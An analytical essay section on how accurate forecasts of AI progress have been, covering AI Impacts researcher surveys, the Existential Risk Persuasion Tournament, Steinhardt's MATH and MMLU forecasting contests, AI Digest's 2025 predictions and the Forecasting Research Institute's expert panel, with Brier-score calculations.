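OpenAI's announcement met the conditions of having a dated copy and a deadline, but it was not specific enough. In October 2025, people outside the company had no test that would tell them in September 2026 whether the intern existed. Altman wrote that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which describes how much computing power it would use rather than what it would be able to do.

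The announcement was also a goal, and OpenAI could affect whether it was met. It could move staff and computing power to the project as the deadline approached, and it could choose when to declare success. DeepMind was in a similar position before AlphaGo, but Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were independent opponents and the rules of Go determined who won.

Even so, outsiders could learn something from the goal, because OpenAI's researchers knew their unreleased models much better than anyone else and publicly committed to a target eleven months away. OpenAI's September 2026 claim would have been embarrassing if its system had been much less capable. The automated researcher due in March 2028 will be easier to judge if, before the deadline, OpenAI publishes the tasks the system has to do and lets someone else score them.

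## Surveys of AI researchers

Legg, Hinton and Karpathy chose to forecast in public, and people remember their forecasts partly because the men are famous. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have published a forecast. The longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, which questioned authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Who answered

For the 2016 round, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about 21 percent, answered. By 2023 it was writing to everyone it could reach who had published in six conferences and journals, roughly 20,000 people. The 2024 round took place in December, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report,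 the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, and 1,580 remained after it removed replies from people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in its 2023 invitation, which gave people with strong views about AI risk little reason to answer more often. It also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to answer as the average person invited, and those who did answer expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents. If everyone had answered, the predicted dates would therefore probably have been slightly earlier.

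Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks its sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these conferences. This gap matters more for whether frontier researchers can see breakthroughs coming.

### How three numbers become a date

AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime. Some give the years by which they expect the chance of it existing to reach three fixed probabilities, while others give the probability that it will exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers in the second form tend to imply later dates.

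The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

where *Fᵢ(t)* is the chance that respondent *i* gives to arrival by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when *F* reaches 50 percent. People usually call it the median, but it needn't be the date that the middle respondent would give. Suppose three researchers each think the chance is the same every year, and their own 50 percent dates are 10, 20 and 200 years away. The middle researcher says 20 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50 percent after between 25 and 26 years, because the very late answer pulls it back.

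Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging need judgement calls. Three points leave a lot of freedom in the fit, especially for the years after the last point. This is one reason not to read much into a difference of a year or two between rounds. Published figures for the 2022 round alone differ by a year, with Portfolio giving 2059 and Sarma and colleagues giving 2060.

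| Round | Answers | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

### What the dates can prove

Nobody can tell yet how accurate these medians are. If machines outperform people at everything in 2030, the 2016 median will have been 31 years too late, but that would be only one event to judge by, and the respondents also gave earlier dates some probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reports that the respondents' combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this happening by 2027.

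All three revisions between rounds in the table moved the every-task date earlier. A forecaster who uses all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind, since if she could, she should change it now. But if each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have moved the date earlier one time in eight, and the first revision was tiny, so this is only weak evidence that researchers' initial forecasts are too late.

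A separate team repeated the survey in late 2019 and included some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily have been due to chance. Newly contacted researchers gave answers much like those of 2016.

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, even though GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared in 2020. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 survey and the next one, though the survey results can't confirm this. If this is right, the average researcher changed their mind at about the same time as the public and because of the same products, even though people in the field could have tried GPT-3 more than two years earlier.

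Survey respondents put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. This drop of 27 years in about eight counts against the idea that conference authors get early warning. It also counts against the simplest form of the stopped-clock claim, that researchers give the same number of years whenever they are asked.

The single date doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. The two groups can't both be well informed about the same facts and reasoning well from them.

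### Every task and every occupation

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that researchers have no model comes from the 2016 round. AI Impacts put the main question to some respondents in a different form. It asked when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. The every-task version gave a 50 percent date 45 years away, while the every-occupation version gave one 122 years away. (Yudkowsky, counting from 2017, wrote 44 and 121.)

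The date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. The occupation version also excluded jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, which makes its condition slightly easier to meet. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups of respondents were much alike, and the 77-year gap must come from the questions.

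Yudkowsky's explanation is that respondents had no real forecast and made one up to suit the question. But those who got the occupation version also answered other questions first. They estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had been thinking about the hardest cases before they reached the main question, whereas the other group may have pictured the arrival of one impressive machine.

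The order of the questions probably explains much of the gap, because the last of many events tends to come much later than a typical one. Listing the missing pieces could likewise have made Karpathy think computers were further from understanding the Obama joke. But this doesn't fully excuse the respondents, because someone with a settled view of how AI will develop would already have considered surgeons, and a few questions about them wouldn't change her forecast by 77 years. It is less clear which date to prefer. Working through particular jobs may have made people think more carefully, or it may have made them forget that a single advance could automate many jobs at once. Asking a third group the every-task question after the same series of jobs would show how much the order matters.

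The gap between the survey's two dates has appeared in every round. It was 56 years in the latest one, and Portfolio reports that the team still doesn't know why it is so large. A news story that gives only 2042 therefore reports the earlier of two dates that the survey supports.

Definitions can shift the answer just as far. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22 percent said it already existed. About 52 percent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The sample is small and we don't know how representative it is, but the answers suggest that the field doesn't agree on what general AI is.

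### Checking the milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when AI would master 32 narrower tasks, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. The table lists nine tasks whose median predicted date was 2026 or earlier and whose outcome is reasonably public, whether or not AI has mastered them. "On time" means within two years before or after the median date.

| Task | Median forecast | What happened | Result |
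|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | People were still winning the yearly contest in 2021 | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes in 2024, but slowly | Late |
| Beat the best players at the strategy game StarCraft II | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of players in 2019 | Disputed |
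| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | GPT-4, 2023 | On time |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | OpenAI's Whisper, 2022 | On time |
| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | Early |
| Beat professional testers at all the Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57, 2020 | Early |
| Write a history essay that earns a high school grade | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Early |

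If AlphaStar counts, four tasks came early, three came on time and two came late. The question required a program that could beat the best players at least half the time using only a video of the screen. AlphaStar got its information from the game's interface, and it was better than 99.8 percent of players, which doesn't show that it could beat the best. On a strict reading, nobody had met the condition by 2024, and the count becomes three early, three on time and three late.

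Whether Codex completed the Python task is a similar judgment call. The question described a system that would work out an algorithm from a description of sorted lists and some examples, but Codex had been trained on a great deal of code, including many copies of the algorithm the question gave as an example. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker. A strict judge could reject all three cases and a generous one could accept them all, so the same nine forecasts look either somewhat too early or somewhat too late. Levermore reviewed all 32 tasks in early 2023 and found that ten had been reached, about as many as the nine implied by the median forecasts.

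For tasks the respondents expected AI to do within ten years, their forecasts were not consistently too late. They predicted fairly well how much AI would achieve by 2026, but were worse at predicting which tasks it would be able to do. They were too optimistic about laundry and about a game that depends on predicting how objects fall, and too pessimistic about writing essays and code.

The researchers were badly wrong about mathematics. In 2016 their median date for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American and Canadian university students, was about 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, a score no student came close to. The model could take far longer than a student gets, but that hardly accounts for a 25-year error. The Putnam forecast isn't in the table because its date hasn't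 come, but none of the late results in the table could make up for an error of that size.

The 2023 respondents, who had seen GPT-4, did little better. VentureBeat reports that they expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals in 22 years, and to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in 27. OpenAI claimed a solution to a case of Navier–Stokes less than three years later. If that claim holds up, how surprised should they be? With a steady yearly chance that reaches 50 percent after 27 years, the chance of success within three years is

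1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 0.07

About one event in fourteen should surprise a good forecaster that much. One such result is not strong evidence of poor forecasting, and the theorems and the prize problem count as one result because the same advance in reasoning models produced both.

Other forecasts from that round are too recent to judge. The respondents thought AI would probably be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, they also expected it to write a bestseller before 2030. The median forecast for a bestseller in 2016 was about 2049, so the expected date moved about twenty years earlier in seven years.

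### The Go question

The 2016 AI Impacts survey, run in the months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. For comparison, the question included estimates that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his lifetime and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million against itself. The median forecast was about 17 years away. Readers sometimes mistake this for a forecast of when a computer would first beat the best players, and cite it as proof that experts thought Go was decades away just after a computer had won.

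In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, needed 4.9 million games of self-play to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. That was far fewer than before, but still about a hundred times as many as Lee had played. The forecast isn't due until about 2034, and it isn't evidence of whether anyone foresaw AlphaGo. It does show that the respondents, or at least the question writers, were considering what the method still couldn't do, even after a famous result.

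### Who expects it sooner

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI. If expertise helped people foresee a breakthrough, the most expert respondents should have given different dates from the rest. The forecasts did differ greatly by where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia gave a combined date 30 years away, while those with one from North America gave a date 74 years away.

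Forecasts by researchers in Asia and North America differed by 44 years, so at least one group was far off. The two groups read the same papers and met at the same conferences, so different evidence probably doesn't explain the gap. Something other than technical knowledge, perhaps a general attitude to technology, must have had a large influence on their answers.

The effect of closeness to the subject on forecasts is harder to test with these data. AI Impacts puts most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so that it can fit more in. In a sample of 352, few roboticists would have been asked the question about laundry, so only a very large difference between their answers and everyone else's would have been detectable.

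Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s. The predictions tended to put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that those of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. This seemed to settle whether expertise helps, and writers have cited it ever since as proof that it doesn't.

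The comparison of experts with non-experts was probably based on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts later noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and had taken "expert authority" to mean that the person making it was an expert. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and Sotala agreed that they had probably made this mistake. Many of the supposed non-experts were AI researchers who had given an argument instead of relying on their authority.

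When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on building human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or people who think a goal is near may be more likely to work on it. The correction doesn't affect the clustering at 15 to 25 years, because the clustering doesn't depend on who counts as an expert, and it fits Yudkowsky's argument well. But similar dates would not have proved that experts and laypeople were equally accurate, and both groups could have been right.

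### Misjudging their colleagues

Researchers can also be wrong about what their own field believes. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field they thought would agree.

In a 2022 survey, only 17 percent of researchers agreed that scaling up existing methods, with the computing power and data likely to exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent would agree. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought the study of linguistic structure was important.

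Michael's team ran the survey a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the result supports Gwern's impression that believers in scaling were still a minority. It doesn't show who was right, since the statement covers the rest of the century. But it affects how much to trust claims about what a field expected, such as DeepMind's remark that people had thought a win at Go was at least a decade away. Such claims are usually impressions, and in this survey researchers who read one another's papers were wrong about their own field's views by 30 percentage points.

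### What insiders say about automating their own work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field et al., 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, rather than the fifteen-minute questionnaires given to conference authors. The interviews covered whether AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own progress. Twenty of the 25 named this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

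The 25 participants largely agreed that, in the near future, AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI development, and would slowly turn from assistants into developers that work on their own. Their predictions diverged after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. That difference could reflect what the companies' staff have seen in private, or what they have chosen to spend their careers on. The sample was small and the team picked it rather than drawing it at random, so the counts can't represent the whole field.

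The study bears on Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge, though it gives no median date that anyone could score. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best coding and research systems for internal use. This has already begun, since OpenAI's mathematics results came from a model it hadn't released. If it continues, the researchers AI Impacts finds through published papers will know less each year about the systems whose progress they are forecasting.

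## Forecasting tournaments scored against outcomes

Forecasting tournaments ask about the next few years, so several of them now have results that most surveys still lack.

### Scoring a probability

For a single question, the Brier score that Levermore used is just the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the outcome counts as 1 and the scores are

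Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly, the experts slightly less so. If no AI had won gold, both scores would have been excellent, about 0.007 for the experts and 0.001 for the other group.

The rule also rewards honesty. If you believe the chance is *q* but state *p*, you should expect to score

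q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A professor who calls a breakthrough distant to protect her reputation, or a chief executive who calls it close to please investors, would lose accuracy by doing the same in a tournament.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030.

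By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 25% | 7.2% |
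| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least this good, a well-calibrated group's figures should average about 50 percent over many questions. With four independent questions, such a group would average 24.6 percent or lower about 4 percent of the time, and 9.7 percent or lower about 0.1 percent of the time. The questions weren't independent, so chance could produce averages this low more often than that. Still, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

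Subject knowledge helped on these four questions, but some of that knowledge may just have been awareness of recent news. In the summer of 2022 Google's model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7 to 50 percent. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor who had been running his own forecasting contest, notes that the superforecasters initially gave only a 5 percent chance to a 2024 score above 55 percent. They had not accounted for Minerva. The result came out close to the deadline, so the experts may have done better just because they saw it in time.

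### Where the same people expected too much

Forecasts about climate technology missed in the other direction, by being too optimistic. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

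The experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters on both climate questions. They had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, correctly for AI but wrongly for climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore partly reflect optimism about technology in general rather than better knowledge. Two climate questions can't settle this, but they count against the idea that people close to a technology always underestimate its progress.

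Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

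The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule.

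A no-change rule always fails when a breakthrough happens. Someone who predicted "no AI gold medal" every year would have been right until 2025. The rule can therefore have the best average score in a tournament and still be useless for Yudkowsky's purpose. Trend extrapolation is a more serious rival because it can predict change. It matched or beat both the specialists and the superforecasters here, and in computer Go it had beaten most of the people who judged by difficulty.

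The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust, so they compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that people who had forecast 2024 well did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than the others.

### A year of progress on MATH

Steinhardt had started testing forecasters a year before the tournament. In August 2021 his research group, which created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

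Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were far outside the range the forecasters thought likely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognizing actions in videos, but somewhat slower on classifying images altered to fool a computer.

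Google published the MATH result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecasts would have been slightly too high. Benchmark scores often rise in jumps, so the same forecast can look too low or too high depending on whether a jump comes just before or just after the annual deadline. With the later publication date, the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following summer unless they had revised their forecasts.

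The forecasters might also have done badly because the platform limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40 percent chance that removing this limit would have brought the MMLU result within his likely range. He didn't think it would have saved his MATH forecast, which he called "quite poor". Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and no such limit on its answers. The 2022 score of 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

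Steinhardt thought that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the professional forecasters. In 2021 he had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50 percent on MATH by 2025, and he believed he was already more optimistic than most researchers. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This was another case of judging by felt difficulty, and it proved wrong within a year or so. But Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from researchers, and he invited them to register some for the next round.

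Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast and so slightly below what he had expected. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well as he did, while the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. He was grading his own forecasts, and he had only two questions to go on. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 by comparing them with newer ones from Metaculus.

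Sarma and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. That describes the first year well, but in the second year an expert who wrote down probabilities was about right.

Steinhardt suspected that writing the forecasts down made the difference. In the first year he had judged experts by what they said in hallway conversations, but in the second they gave formal probabilities and had a little money at stake. Most of Yudkowsky's examples are also casual remarks. If researchers become less pessimistic when asked for a number, then some of their apparent ignorance is just the way people talk when nothing depends on the answer. Steinhardt also mentions another possible explanation, that researchers who bother to register a forecast are the ones who have thought about it.

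His forecast also used the kind of explicit reasoning that Yudkowsky said he had never seen from researchers. He listed ways MATH scores could improve, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how many points each might add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models usually also train on more data.

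### Forecasts about more than benchmarks

Forecasters have often been too optimistic about measures of AI progress other than benchmarks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament of 111 questions on Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

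Prieto looked at where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast. If the crowd is unbiased, half of the true values should fall above its median, a tenth should fall in its top tenth, and so on. Across all the questions, the true values were spread about that evenly. But when he separated the questions by type, the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. It may have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

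Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI advances faster than people expect on tests and more slowly in the world. One measure of computing power was a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Nearly all the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

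The Metaculus crowd wasn't very accurate in either direction. The site used a logarithmic score, which compares the probability a forecast puts near the true value with the probability an even spread over the whole range would put there. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the even spread. The crowd averaged 0.701 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions. When it was too optimistic, it tended to be much too optimistic, and the true value was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast than anywhere else below the median.

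Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI progress also depends on the period. Prieto mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive signs that Metaculus had expected faster progress than occurred.

### Scoring your own forecasts

In January 2017, Brundage checked all his old predictions, which individual forecasters rarely do. Early in 2016 he had plotted the best programs' median score across several dozen Atari video games, as a percentage of human performance. He extended the trend as both a straight line and an exponential curve, and predicted a median between 190 and 250 percent by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers then reported medians, one near the bottom of this range and one near the top. Only the higher one counted, because he was forecasting the best result.

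Trend extrapolation worked for a year, on a measure that was already rising steadily. Brundage claimed little more than that. He had judged the range by eye, without error bars. He thought his other forecasts from that year were reasonably well calibrated but admitted he might be biased. He hadn't calculated a Brier score because he had never attached probabilities to most of those forecasts, and he had trouble finding them all.

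He published a list of forecasts for 2017 with confidence levels. He gave an 80 percent chance that the median Atari score would be between 300 and 500 percent, and a 95 percent chance that there would be no broadly human-level AI by the end of the year. He also gave a 50 percent chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. These forecasts could be scored, but interpreting the scores would require a baseline. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80 percent should expect a Brier score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), since one such forecast in five will be wrong on average.

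In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence revisited the predictions she had made for the year in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious. Forecasters who expect to have been too cautious can also be too quick to mark themselves wrong. She later decided that her prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed too, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

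### Forecasts for 2025

The most accurate set of AI forecasts in recent years came from people who expected very fast progress. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

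| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
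| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench. This was a much better record than the professionals had in 2021. The forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises, or they may always expect fast progress, and progress that year was fast. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than those who expected it later. This agrees with the 2022 tournament, where accuracy over two or three years did not indicate who was right over eighty years.

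The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Some of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Forecasters had to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities, and some thought the company would be reluctant to admit to a higher risk.

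### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more regular test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts about every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the experts' forecasts mostly fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The experts also disagreed a lot with one another, which accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

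The panel's early results look like those of 2022. In late 2025, its median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

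A reader's comment makes the miss look smaller. The set had only 15 hard problems, so the score of 33 percent meant five solved and the experts' forecast of 14 percent meant about two. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. With so few problems, the standard error of a score of 33 percent is about 12 points. The rules also made a high result more likely, because the organisers change the problems from time to time and the question counts the best score on any version. The answer can now only stay at 33 percent or go up. Experts who overlooked this rule would have forecast too low even if they had judged the models correctly.

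In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete. The research organisation METR measures this length by the time a human expert would need. At the start of the survey, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

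It had therefore already passed the public's forecast, and the experts' median allowed for only about 10 percent more growth in the remaining seven and a half months. The experts' forecast was defensible, since going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December would have meant doubling about every seven months. But one model made most of that gain in less than three weeks, just as one paper had done on MATH. The final result won't be known until the end of the year.

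In the same survey, experts expected AI to reach 8 hours at 80 percent success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. In 2022, the superforecasters were more cautious about AI than the experts. Over nine months, they also raised their estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale, by about twice as much as the experts did. They may have learned more from their errors because forecasting for a living gives them plenty of practice at doing so.

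### Short questions and missing people

All this evidence comes from forecasts over a few months or years. Superforecasters earned their name on similar questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd was no less accurate about two years ahead than within a year, which is mildly encouraging. The 2022 tournament's next questions come due in 2030. The panel has also forecast much rarer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its experts gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but that forecast will provide little evidence of their accuracy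 for a long time.

Most of the scored questions are about benchmarks, because organisers can write down in advance what a score of 50 percent means. Discoveries are much harder to define this way. The 2022 tournament asked forecasters whether human-level AI would exist by 2030, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. LEAP asks its panellists whether most of them will agree that such AI exists, so they have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

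One of LEAP's questions does concern a discovery. In the late summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that implies about 6 percent in the first year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim came about a year later. If mathematicians accept it, a real discovery will have surprised the experts. The same event surprised the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey, so it shouldn't count twice.

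Frontier researchers are also scarce in these tests. The 277 experts who replied in the panel's second round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2* (2025)). Some of the industry group may build leading models, but the published categories don't identify them. The AI Digest forecasters were mostly early in their careers. Comparing experts with superforecasters in these groups mainly shows whether following AI closely helps people forecast it. It provides little evidence about researchers whose unpublished results might have given them warning.

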